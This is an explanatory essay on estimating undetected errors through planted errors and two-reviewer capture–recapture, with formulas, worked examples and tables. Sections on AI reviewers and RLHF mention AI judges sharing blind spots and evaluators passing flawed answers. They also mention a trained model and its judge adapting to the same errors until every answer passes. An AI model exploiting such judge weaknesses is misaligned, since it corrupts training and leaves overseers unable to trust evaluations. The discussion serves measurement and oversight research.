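# Planted Errors and Capture–Recapture: Estimating What Reviewers Miss

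## Why missed errors have to be estimated

Reviewers can count the errors they find but not the ones they miss. Two methods estimate the number missed. In error seeding, someone plants a known number of errors in the work and counts how many the reviewers catch. In capture–recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, someone compares the findings of separate reviewers and uses the overlap to estimate how many errors they all missed. Software engineers borrowed both methods in the 1970s, and researchers now also plant errors to test AI systems that review papers and code.

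Suppose a reviewer spends two weeks checking a very long program written by an AI system and reports 40 flaws. The program may contain another 5 flaws or another 50, and the reviewer can't tell from the list of 40 which is more likely.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate a widely used tool for running JavaScript into another programming language. Claude is a language model made by his employer, Anthropic. It produced a single change of just over a million lines in 11 days. "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?" he asks (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that awaits approval). He ran a large existing set of automatic tests and had two AI reviewers check every change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. He shows some of the bugs the reviewers caught, but even a complete list would not show how many bugs got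 past the tests and both reviewers.

The total number of errors matters because it determines how much fixing one of them helps. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column on measuring software security, takes up the security researcher Bruce Schneier's question of whether the weaknesses in software are sparse or dense. Fixing one weakness makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. The total also bears on whether to pay for another round of review, but as *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) explains for software inspections, nobody can count all the defects in a system until it has been in use for a while, long after that decision has been made.

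### The missing number

Each of the 40 reports is either right or wrong, and the developers can find out which by looking. Say that 36 of them point to real flaws and 4 are false alarms. A false alarm is a reported error that is not one. The results then fit into a small table:

| | Reviewer reported it | Reviewer did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real flaw** | 36 | unknown (5? 50?) |
| **Not a flaw** | 4 false alarms | sound code, rightly passed over |

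The miss rate is the share of existing errors that a reviewer fails to report. In the table, it is the upper right cell divided by the total of the upper row. If the reviewer overlooked 5 flaws, the miss rate is 5 out of 41, or about 12%. If the reviewer overlooked 50, it is 50 out of 86, or about 58%. The same 40 reports could therefore come from a very good reviewer or a rather poor one, and further work on the reports can't show which, because the calculation needs the true number of errors, which is unknown.

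*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. For 60 randomly chosen papers, people judged whether each mistake the checker reported was genuine. This could not show what the checker had missed, so the study also inserted 90 mistakes and counted how many the checker found.

A reviewer can also lower their miss rate without getting better at finding errors, since anyone who flags every line misses nothing. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) argues that a developer can tune an AI auditor to any detection rate by letting it block more, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate. A reviewer who reports no errors is just as hard to assess, because the work may be flawless or the reviewer may be unable to see the flaws. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI judges that check automated transaction agents, argues that a reported error rate of zero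 puts no limit on the true rate without independent data, such as human review.

The miss rate describes how a reviewer did on a whole piece of work. An error's detection probability is the chance that a given reviewer finds it under given conditions. The conditions matter because the same reviewer has a different chance with a free afternoon than ten minutes before a deadline. The error itself matters at least as much. Almost anyone will notice a program that crashes on starting. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, gives some reasons why other errors are harder to find: they can be near the end of a program, inside a loop, or hidden by another error. The report notes that hard data were scarce, but gives a general impression that some errors turn up for any debugger while others are consistently difficult to find.

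### Why a second opinion does not settle it

The natural remedy is to ask a second reviewer to check the same program. Suppose they find six real flaws that the first reviewer overlooked. This is useful, and the number of missed flaws in the upper right cell falls by six, but that number is still unknown.

If a second reviewer finds nothing new, there may be few errors left, or both reviewers may have the same blind spot. There is reason to expect shared blind spots. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how people evaluating language models' answers tend to trust fluent, well-organised text. They skim it, match keywords, and fill gaps in the reasoning without noticing. A second reviewer with the same habits will probably miss the same error.

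Replacing the second person with a machine does not guarantee an independent check either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the errors of AI judges can carry over to judges from different model families. A third or tenth reviewer may also miss the same errors as the others. More reviewers will usually find more errors, but when they stop finding new ones, the number left is still unknown.

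### The fish pond

Biologists have the same problem when they count the fish in a pond. They can't drain it, and they see only the fish they net. They can estimate the total in two ways.

One way to estimate the number of fish in a pond is to add 100 marked fish, give them time to mix with the others, and then cast a net. If the net brings up 60 of the marked fish, it probably brought up about 60% of the unmarked ones too, so dividing the number of unmarked fish caught by 0.6 gives a rough estimate of how many were in the pond.

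With errors in place of fish, the marked ones are planted errors. A planted error is an error that someone inserts on purpose and records, so that its detection can be checked; other writers call it seeded, injected or inserted. A natural error arose in the ordinary making of the work, and nobody knows that it exists until someone finds it. McConnell (1997) calls natural errors "indigenous", which keeps the flavour of the pond. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, sets out the procedure for software: someone puts faults into the code without telling the testers, and the share that the testers discover serves as a measure of how well they are doing on everything else. Scaling up the count of natural errors found by that share gives an estimate of the natural total. (Someone also has to remember to take the planted faults out again.)

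The other way, which adds no fish to the pond, is to catch some, tag them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If almost every fish in the second catch already has a tag, the first catch must have included most of the fish in the pond. If hardly any do, the pond holds many more fish than were caught. The Danish marine biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used the method on plaice, and wildlife biologists have relied on versions of it ever since.

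Here two reviewers replace the two catches. In the 1977 Air Force report, two people debug the same program independently, and each keeps a list of errors. Errors on both lists correspond to the tagged fish that were caught again, and the total is estimated from the lengths of the two lists and the number of shared entries. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains the same reasoning from the point of view of one team, which checks what share of the bugs already found by others it also found. That share is the team's detection rate for known bugs, and it applies to the other bugs only "if unknown bugs are not fundamentally different".

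Planting errors works with a single reviewer, but someone has to invent believable ones. Comparing two reviewers' lists needs no invented errors, but it requires a second full review, done independently of the first.

### Errors that train the next system

In most reviews, a missed error stays in the work until it causes trouble. When people's judgements are used to train an AI system, a missed error can also affect what the system learns.

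Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call this method fundamentally limited by how well people can evaluate the answers. When an evaluator overlooks an error, the answer is recorded with a good rating, and nothing in the record distinguishes it from the answers that deserved one. When the OpenAI team ran an AI critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human annotator had rated "flawless", it found errors in some of them.

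Misses and false alarms also do unequal damage here. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. (They call the accepted wrong answer a "false positive", because their judge is looking for correct answers rather than for errors. For someone looking for errors it is a miss.)

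*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that when the same model is both being trained and acting as the judge, the model and the judge may adapt to the same errors, which can build up until the judge passes every answer.

A milder version of this difficulty arises when evaluators check a finished system. If they report half as many errors in this year's model as in last year's, the new model may make half as many errors, or it may make just as many in more polished prose or longer code, where errors are harder to see. Raw counts can't distinguish these cases, but an estimate of the evaluators' miss rate on each model would help.

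### When to believe the answer

Geer lists four conditions that must hold before anyone can trust an estimate of the number of frogs in a pond. Catching and marking the frogs must not change how they behave, the marked frogs must mix completely with the rest, every frog must have the same chance of being caught, and the population must stay the same between catches. For reviewers and errors, most of the doubt concerns three questions.

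Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because people invent the sort that come to mind, or harder if they are trying to be clever. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and says that how their distribution compares with that of errors in real papers "remains unknown". McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation that the bugs people inserted were quite different from the ones language models produce unprompted. McConnell advises spreading planted errors over all of a program's functions and every degree of severity, from crashes to cosmetic slips. That is sensible, though two errors of equal severity in the same function can still differ greatly in how visible they are. It is also hard to check directly whether planted errors match natural ones, because the natural errors available for comparison are mostly ones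 that somebody has already found, and those are likely to be the easier ones.

If two reviewers both find the easy errors and both overlook the hard ones, their lists will agree closely and the estimated total will be too low, because in effect they have counted only the easy errors. Two debuggers with different techniques may instead be, in the words of the 1977 report, "fishing in different waters", so that their lists share little and the estimate is too high. With only two lists, the counts alone cannot show which of these has happened, or whether both have happened and partly cancelled out.

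Reviewers who know or suspect that someone has planted errors may read more closely than usual, in which case the test underestimates the share of errors they miss in ordinary work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on whether AI assistance really saves time, describes a simple model in which a worker weighs the time spent checking a draft against the chance that it contains an error and the harm of letting that error through. The higher the error rate the worker expects, the longer they check, and below a certain expected rate it makes sense to stop checking. Reviewers who suspect planting have reason to expect more errors than usual. Comparing two reviewers' lists avoids planting but can also change behaviour, since a reviewer who knows that a colleague is reading the same pages might read less carefully.

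## Estimating what remains from the share of planted errors found

Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a program before a review, and the reviewers report 16 of them (80%) along with 40 natural errors. If they also found 80% of the natural errors, the natural total is 40 / 0.8 = 50, and about 10 natural errors remain. Four planted errors also remain, and Cameron counts these among the faults left in the code.

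The same steps work for any numbers. Let S be the number of errors planted, s the number of those that the reviewers find, n the number of natural errors they find, and N the unknown natural total. Setting the two shares equal gives n/N = s/S, and therefore:

N ≈ n × S/s

Harlan Mills of IBM's Federal Systems Division proposed the method in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* (1972). The 1977 Air Force report *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits him with the idea of planting errors and M. Hyman with the version that compares two debuggers' lists. Richards's *Computer Software* (1974), a report for the US Navy, explains Mills's reasoning in some detail.

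### The model behind the formula

The 1977 report compares the errors in a program to balls in an urn that differ only in colour. Planted errors are red and natural errors are white. Reviewing the program is like reaching in blindfolded and taking out a handful. In the example, the handful contains 56 balls, 16 of them red.

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things from a. If every handful of n + s balls is equally likely, the chance of getting exactly s red ones is:

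C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(N + S, n + s)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, the standard formula for drawing without putting anything back. The reviewers know everything in it except N, so they can ask which value of N makes their result most probable. The probability under a total of N, divided by the probability under N − 1, simplifies to N(N + S − n − s) / ((N − n)(N + S)). That ratio is above 1 when N is smaller than nS/s and below 1 when N is larger. The probability therefore rises up to nS/s and falls afterwards, which is where the simple proportion put the estimate. (In the example 49 and 50 tie for the top.)

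The urn model assumes that every remaining error, planted or natural, is equally likely to be found next, and that nobody introduces new errors while fixing old ones. It also assumes that the count of natural errors found is correct. If 4 of the 40 reports were false alarms, the estimate would drop from 50 to 45.

### How far chance can move the estimate

With only 20 planted errors, the reviewers' detection rate of 16 out of 20 is uncertain. The exact 95% interval, a range built to contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated trials, runs from about 56% to 94%. Since the reviewers found 40 natural errors, the total would be about 42 if the rate is 94% and about 71 if it is 56%. Between 2 and 31 natural errors could therefore remain, and this range accounts only for the uncertainty in the share of planted errors found.

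People who use the method often leave out the interval. In McConnell's example, 31 of 50 planted errors and 600 natural errors are found, which gives an estimate of 967 natural errors in total. The same kind of interval around 31 out of 50 would put the total between roughly 800 and 1,270.

Luck also affects how many natural errors reviewers find. If a program had 50 natural errors and the detection rate was known to be exactly 80%, reviewers could still find 35 one time and 45 another, giving estimates from about 44 to 56. The 1977 report's method allows for both sources of chance by treating all the errors found, planted and natural, as one random draw. In the example, it gives a range of about 42 to 72, which is hardly wider than before, mainly because the exact interval is conservative.

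Some of the estimate's imprecision arises because reviewers can only catch a whole number of planted errors. With 40 natural errors found, catching 15, 16 or 17 planted errors would give estimates of 53.3, 50 or 47.1, with no values possible in between. One planted error either way therefore changes the estimated number remaining by about 3. The 1977 report calls this "integer error". Catching one fewer planted error also raises the estimate by more than catching one extra lowers it, so the estimates are slightly too high on average. In one of the report's examples, the true total is 270 but the average estimate is 284. Adding 1 to each count before calculating, and subtracting 1 from the resulting total, brings the average back to 270. In the running example, this correction only changes the estimate from 50 to 49.4.

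Planting more errors narrows the confidence interval. Estimating the total within a relative margin e at 95% confidence requires about 3.84 × (1 − p) / (p × e²) planted errors, where p is the chance of finding a planted error. This formula accounts only for uncertainty in the share of planted errors found.

| Share of planted errors found | Planted for ±20% | Planted for ±10% | Planted for ±5% |
|---|---|---|---|
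| 80% | 24 | 96 | 384 |
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 1,537 |
| 20% | 384 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Poor reviewers need far more planted errors than good ones for the same precision, which is a problem because their misses matter most. Even a margin of ±10% on the total leaves considerable uncertainty about how many errors remain. On a total of 50, it is ±5, or half of the 10 errors thought to remain.

The 1977 report suggests starting from a rough guess of the total number of errors, planted ones included. If the guess is 150 and the desired standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is 30, one could plant 40 errors and review until 50 of either kind had been found. About 13 of those 50 would be planted. *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (Farr, 1983) reports a stricter rule from Schick and Wolverton, that the expected number of planted errors among those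 found should be above 20. The 16 in the running example are too few by that rule.

### Planting compared with counting repeat finds

Instead of planting errors, testers can track natural ones after finding them. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) compared the options for a program under continuous testing. In a removal design, testers fix each fault when they find it and estimate the total from how quickly the rate of new discoveries falls. In a recapture design, they leave a counter at the fault's location to record how often the tests would have hit the same fault again. Testers can plant faults under either design.

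The paper calculates standard errors for a program with 400 natural faults and checks them against 500 simulated test runs per setting. The figures below are the calculated ones.

| Natural faults found | Faults planted | Standard error, removal | Standard error, recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0 | 737 | 137 |
| 18% | 40 | 139 | 100 |
| 18% | 200 | 73 | 67 |
| 63% | 0 | 54 | 24 |
| 63% | 40 | 38 | 22 |
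| 63% | 200 | 25 | 20 |

Early in testing, removal on its own is close to useless. Its standard error is 737 on a total of 400 faults, and 54% of the simulated runs at that stage produced no finite estimate. Planting only 40 faults makes a large difference. Recapture on its own does better than removal because repeat finds, like planted faults, provide a set of known faults against which to measure the tests.

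To get these gains, testers spend time on planted faults and repeat finds that they could have spent on new faults. When Lloyd and colleagues count every find of any kind as the same amount of effort, planting is still well worthwhile early on. Once testers have found about two thirds of the faults, planting gains nothing, and removal becomes preferable to recapture. The calculation leaves out the effort of inventing the planted faults, which would further weaken the case for planting.

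The comparison fits automatic tests better than human readers. A test can hit the same fault twice by chance, but a person who has already found an error is unlikely to discover it anew, so with people a second reviewer must replace the counter. The paper also assumes that planted faults and all others are equally easy to find, so it compares the designs only on chance error.

### Errors of unequal difficulty

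The 1977 report questions whether errors are equally easy to find and offers three models. Model 1 is the urn model. Model 2 sorts errors into categories of difficulty and assumes that errors are equally easy to find only within a category. Model 3 also assumes that someone knows what share of the program's errors falls into each category.

One of the report's examples shows the difference. A program contains 2,000 errors, and here 500 of them are planted.

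| Category | All errors | Planted | Found | Found and planted | Estimate of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 400 | 480 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 600 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 600 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 | 580 | 170 | |

Model 1 ignores the categories and uses only the bottom row. It gives 500 × 580 / 170, or about 1,706, which is nearly 300 too low. Model 2 applies the formula to each row and estimates the easy and medium errors correctly. It has no estimate for the hard errors, because nobody found any, and therefore no total. The report suggests continuing until the hard errors begin to appear in useful numbers.

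Model 3 avoids the gap. If 60% of the program's errors are known to be easy, then 1,200 easy errors imply 2,000 in all. The medium errors, at 30%, imply the same total. These totals agree because the counts are ideal. With slightly different counts (150 easy and 12 medium planted errors found, instead of 160 and 10), the two categories give totals of 2,133 and 1,667. Model 3 also allows planting errors in the same 60:30:10 proportions as the program's own, so that the simple formula works again without sorting the results.

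All of this depends on people being able to tell how hard an error was to find just by looking at it. Model 3 also requires the ratio of hard errors to easy ones, which is difficult to know when nobody has found the program's hard errors. Its estimate for the hard category comes entirely from the assumed 10%.

### When natural errors are harder to find

The error in Model 1's total can be written as a single number. The detectability ratio is the average detection probability of natural errors divided by that of planted errors. On average, the reviewers find N times the natural detection probability. With enough planting, the share s/S settles at the planted detection probability. Dividing one by the other, as the formula does, gives:

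estimate → N × detectability ratio

The estimate is right in the long run only if reviewers find the same share of natural errors as of planted ones. In the 1977 example, 80% of the planted errors were easy but only 53% of the natural ones were. Reviewers therefore found 34% of the planted errors and 27% of the natural ones, a ratio of 0.80. The formula gives a natural total of about 1,206, which is 0.80 times the true 1,500.

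In the running example the reviewers found 80% of the planted errors, but nothing in their results shows what share of the natural errors they found. The same 40 natural finds fit all of these cases:

| Natural errors found | Detectability ratio | True total | Truly remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.13 | 44 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 50 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 80 | 40 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 200 | 160 |

If reviewers find natural errors only half the time, 40 errors remain, but the formula still gives an estimate of 10. The estimated total is too low by a factor of 1.6, while the estimated number remaining, which matters more for deciding whether to release the program, is too low by a factor of 4. The interval of 42 to 71 also excludes the true total of 80. Planting more errors would make the reviewers more confident in the wrong answer, because with 100 planted and 80 found, the interval shrinks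 to about 46 to 56.

If the planted errors are instead harder to find than the natural ones, the ratio is above 1 and the estimate is too high, so reviewers waste effort looking for errors that don't exist. But natural errors can range from glaring to nearly invisible without biasing the estimate, provided that their average detection probability matches that of the planted ones.

Anyone who knew the ratio could divide by it. Yip, Xi and colleagues (1999), in *Sensitivity-analysis and estimating number-of-faults in removal debugging*, built an estimator that takes the ratio as given, tested how sensitive it was to that assumption, and concluded that information about the ratio is "crucial". Such information is hard to get. Richards thought that planted errors could be modelled on past ones if good records existed, which in 1974 they did not. Farr says it is impossible to check the assumption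 that planted errors are like natural ones, especially late in development. By then people have removed the natural errors that are easy to find, such as misspelled output, and only subtle ones are left, so planted errors that matched the natural ones fairly well at the start of testing may be far too easy to find by the end.

### Mills's stopping rule

Mills also proposed a way to decide when to stop testing, which Richards describes under the name "Assert, Insert and Test". The developers assert that the program has at most k natural errors, then plant S errors and test until they have found every planted one. If they have found more than k natural errors by then, the assertion was false. Otherwise, they accept it with a stated confidence of S / (S + k + 1).

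The formula comes from considering the order in which testers find the errors. Suppose the assertion is only just false, so the program has k + 1 natural errors. With the S planted errors, there are S + k + 1 in total. If all are equally easy to find, every order of discovery is equally likely. The testers expose the false assertion if they find every natural error before the last planted one, which happens exactly when the last error in the order is planted. The chance of that is S / (S + k + 1). If there are more than k + 1 natural errors, the chance is higher.

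The confidence is therefore the chance that the test would have exposed a false assertion, not the probability that the assertion is true. With 20 planted errors and an assertion that there are no natural errors, the confidence is 20/21, or 95%. If the assertion is instead that there are at most 10, the confidence falls to 20/31, or 65%, and getting back to 95% would take 209 planted errors.

Mills recommended charting the running estimate as testing goes on. In Richards's example, the developers plant 8 errors and assert that there are at most 4 natural ones. By the time the testers have found all 8 planted errors, they have also found 3 natural ones. Along the way, the running estimate drops to 2, jumps to 6, and settles at 3. The assertion passes with a confidence of 8/13, or 62%.

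Finding every planted error can take a long time. If the testers in the running example continued until they had found all 20, each natural error would have a 1 in 21 chance of remaining undetected, so on average only 2 or 3 of the 50 would remain. But the testers would have to find about 68 of the program's 70 errors to reach that point. Richards describes a version that stops after a fixed number of planted errors, which gives less confidence. If the testers stop at the 16th of 20 without having found a natural error, their confidence that there are none is 76%, compared with 95% if they find all 20.

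Like the estimate, the rule requires a detectability ratio of 1. Suppose a program has one natural error, which is half as likely as each planted error to turn up in any hour of testing. The chance of finding it before the last of 20 planted errors is then about 81%, but the formula still gives 95%. If the tests could not reach the error at all, they would never find it, and the developers would still declare the program free of errors with 95% confidence.

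Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, rejected using planted bugs to decide when to stop testing. The title uses "capture-and-recapture" for a method that involves planted bugs. He derived a confidence interval, tried the method in a virtual experiment, and concluded that it makes testers find more bugs than necessary before they can stop. He also thought the method unusable in the last phase of testing, because it is very difficult to make enough planted bugs that are equivalent to those still in the program.

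## Estimating what remains from the overlap between two reviewers

The errors one reviewer finds can be used like planted errors to estimate what share of errors another reviewer catches. Suppose two people, A and B, check the same document separately. A finds 30 errors, B finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. B has found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors in the document, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about 4 remain.

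With n1 for the number A finds, n2 for the number B finds and m for the number they share, the estimate is:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

The overlap estimate uses the seeding formula with A's list in place of the planted errors, so it measures B only against errors that A found.

The mathematician George Pólya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the estimate in a one-page note about two people reading the proofs of a book. One notices any given misprint with probability p and the other with probability q. If there are N misprints, they can expect to notice Np and Nq of them. If they also work independently, they can expect to share Npq. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N, so Pólya put the actual counts in place of the expected ones. Subtracting the misprints already noticed leaves a formula for those that both readers missed:

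unnoticed ≈ (n1 − m) × (n2 − m) / m

In the example this is 12 × 6 / 18 = 4. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reach the same result by filling in the empty cell of a table:

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 18 | 12 |
| **A missed it** | 6 | unknown |

If the reviewers are independent, the ratio of errors B found to errors B missed should be the same in both rows. That ratio is 18 to 12 in the upper row, so if B found 6 errors in the lower row, B should have missed 4 there.

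Pólya's readers pointed out that the result was not new. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* quotes a reply that traces it to a 1949 article by Chandra Sekar and Deming, whose method demographers use to estimate vital events such as births and deaths. Ecologists call it the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Frederick Lincoln used returned leg bands to estimate the number of ducks in 1930. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) mentions that Laplace used a related method even earlier, in 1793, to estimate the population of France from birth registers.

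Pólya did not work out how accurate the estimate is. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that for independent readers with fixed detection probabilities, the chance that the estimate is off by more than any given percentage shrinks towards zero as the number of errors grows. His bound is very conservative. For readers who find 75% and 60% of the errors, it guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true total, 95% of the time, only if the text has about 53,000 errors. The usual large-sample approximation gives about 85.

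### Small overlaps

In the example, Schwarz's formulas give a standard error of about 3 and a 95% interval from 35 to 46. The reviewers have already found 36 errors, so anywhere from none to about 10 could remain. The estimate is much less precise when each reviewer finds only a small fraction of the errors. In that case, an expected overlap of 10 errors gives a standard error of more than 35% of the total.

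As with planted errors, small counts tend to make the estimate too high, and Chapman's correction, from 1951, takes the same form as before:

N ≈ (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This changes the 40 in the example to 39.8. Zult et al. (2025), in *Bias correction in multiple systems estimation*, describe Chapman's version as the standard correction, though it works only for two samples. The remaining bias is below 2% when the expected overlap is above 4, and Schwarz repeats the advice to aim for more than 7 shared finds to be reasonably sure of that. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six estimators in simulated two-person inspections of code with 30 defects and concluded that Chapman's was the most suitable.

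If the reviewers find no errors in common, Pólya's formula divides by zero. Chapman's formula still gives a number, but an unreliable one. For example, if A finds 5 errors, B finds 4, and none match, it estimates a total of 29. Schwarz describes a way to calculate a range instead, from a total at which an empty overlap would be very unlikely to one at which it would be almost certain. With these counts, the 95% range is about 10 to about 790. The reviewers can conclude that they have probably missed many errors, but they can't tell how many.

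### Independent work, a fixed text and correct matching

The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently, that the errors are equally easy to find, that the set of errors stays the same, and that someone correctly matches the entries on the two lists that describe the same error. The reviewers need not be equally good, since p and q can differ.

Two reviewers' results can't show whether these assumptions hold. They provide three counts (in the example, 12 errors that only A found, 6 that only B found and 18 that both found), and the model has three unknowns, N, p and q. Some choice of the unknowns fits almost any set of counts perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the assumptions. But the effect of a failed assumption on the estimate can be calculated. The table shows this effect for a document with 40 errors, of which the reviewers miss 4 in every case.

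| What happens | A finds | B finds | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 30 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 4 |
| B has seen A's list and confirms 90% of it | 30 | 33 | 27 | 36.7 | 0.7 |
| B leaves out half of the shared errors because A has reported them | 30 | 15 | 9 | 50 | 14 |
| Nobody notices that 3 pairs of entries match | 30 | 24 | 15 | 48 | 9 |
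| Someone wrongly matches 2 pairs | 30 | 24 | 20 | 36 | 2 |

Pólya called independence "an essential assumption". Keeping the reviewers apart prevents the two problems with B in the table, but their lists may still depend on a common source. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, or HRDAG (2015), which estimates how many killings went unrecorded, warns that two lists of victims overlap too much if their compilers drew on some of the same data. Two code reviewers who start from the same automatic checker's warnings have this problem even if they never speak.

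A fixed set of errors is easier to arrange. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, consider the assumption valid for inspections because all the inspectors read the same document. It fails if the author revises the document between the two reviews. If the author corrects A's errors first, B cannot find any of them, so there is no overlap and the method gives no estimate. Other changes do less harm, but they affect which version of the document the estimate describes. If the author adds 10 new errors before B starts, and B finds 60% of those too, the estimate becomes 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, the number in the second version. If the author instead cuts passages containing half of the errors A found and half of those A missed, B finds 12 errors and shares 9 with A. The estimate is then still 40, the number in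 the first version.

Matching two reviewers' reports is difficult because reviewers often describe the same flaw differently. One may report that a program crashes on an empty file and the other that line 212 never checks the file's length. If someone recognises only a share ρ of the true matches, the estimated total rises from N to N/ρ. Schwarz derives this for fish that lose their tags, and Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, borrow the idea for lists of people with diabetes, where wrong or mistyped details hide some of the matches.

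Checking a sample of the supposedly unmatched cases can correct for this. In one of Schwarz's examples, survey teams looked for tags on 45,595 fish carcasses and found 279. A second team re-examined 8,462 of the carcasses recorded as untagged and found 6 tags that the first teams had missed. This implied that the first teams had found about 90% of the tags, and correcting for the missed ones reduced the estimated population from about 247,000 to 221,000. In a review, someone else could similarly take some of the errors that appear on only one list and look for them on the other.

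False alarms similarly inflate the estimate, because two reviewers are unlikely to raise the same one. If 3 of the 12 errors that only A reported are false alarms, removing them lowers the estimate from 40 to 36.

### Easy and hard errors

Some errors are easy for everyone to find, so two reviewers' lists can overlap more than the estimate assumes, even if the reviewers work separately on the same text and their lists are matched without mistakes. Tierney (1983) warned in *The hazards of optimal proofreading* that a model with one fixed detection probability can lead to "extremely misleading" conclusions if the probability varies between misprints.

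To see how much this matters, let a be A's chance of finding a particular error and b be B's chance of finding the same one. Both can vary from error to error. On average A finds N × mean(a) errors and B finds N × mean(b). If the reviewers work independently, they both find a given error with probability ab, so they share N × mean(ab). The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance:

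mean(ab) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the errors that are easier for A also tend to be easier for B, and negative if they tend to be harder for B. Putting these averages into n1 × n2 / m shows where the estimate settles when there are many errors:

estimate → N / (1 + cov(a, b) / (mean(a) × mean(b)))

Schwarz gives an equivalent formula, which he takes from fisheries research. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low.

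Take a program with 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 45 + 5 = 50. They share 81% of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones, which makes 40.5 + 0.5 = 41. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The reviewers have found 59 different flaws, so the method reports 2 remaining when there are really 41, nearly all of them hard. (In the formula, the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and 100 / (1 + 0.16/0.25) is 61.)

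The counts don't show that the estimate is wrong, because a program with 61 equally easy flaws and two reviewers who each find 82% of them would give the same results. The 95% interval is narrow, from about 58 to 64, and larger counts would only narrow it further around the wrong answer, as with planted errors.

The damage grows quickly with the gap between easy and hard. Each reviewer finds 50 of the 100 flaws in every row below.

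| Chance of finding an easy / hard flaw | Shared | Found in all | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Truly remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% / 40% | 26 | 74 | 96 | 22 | 26 |
| 70% / 30% | 29 | 71 | 86 | 15 | 29 |
| 80% / 20% | 34 | 66 | 74 | 8 | 34 |
| 90% / 10% | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| 100% / 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With each row of the table, the reviewers miss more flaws, yet the method's estimate of how many they missed falls. In the last row they agree completely, and the estimate leaves out every flaw that neither can see. A gap of 60% to 40% does little harm, so flaws don't have to be equally easy to find for the method to work. But Briand and colleagues found that with fewer than four inspectors, the estimates could be substantially too low in real inspections as well.

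A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a team usually wants to know whether it has found a large enough share of the defects to move on, and they test thresholds of 57% and 70%. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the reviewers have found 59% of the flaws, but the method gives an estimate of 97%. A team that relied on this estimate would move on under either threshold. That is the right decision at 57%, but at 70% the team should review the program again.

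Sorting the flaws by difficulty, as the 1977 Air Force report does with planted errors, would remove the bias. Using the numbers that reviewers find and share on average, the estimate is 45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50 for the easy flaws and 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50 for the hard ones. But there is a 61% chance that two reviewers share no hard flaws, which leaves no estimate for the hard group. If they each find 5 and share one, the estimate is 25 instead of 50.

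Another remedy is to make one reviewer equally likely to find every error, because the covariance is then zero however much the other reviewer's chances vary. If A finds 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, but B finds 50% of each, they share 25 and the estimate is 100. B could achieve this by choosing half of the program at random and finding every flaw in it, though few reviewers could be sure of finding them all. Schwarz's more practical advice is to use different methods for the two samples, so that flaws missed by one are no more likely to be missed by the other.

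### Reviewers who specialise

If the reviewers' methods differ too much, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose the 100 flaws are 50 security flaws and 50 mistakes in arithmetic. A, a security specialist, finds 90% of the security flaws and 10% of the arithmetic mistakes, and B does the reverse. Each finds 50 flaws, but only 9% of each kind are found by both, for a total of 9. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 9, or about 278. Together they have found 91 different flaws, so the estimated number remaining is 187, when only 9 actually remain.

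The specialists left 9 flaws unfound, while the two reviewers who both missed the hard flaws left 41. Yet the method makes the specialists look far worse, so a manager who used it to choose between the two pairs would pick the wrong one.

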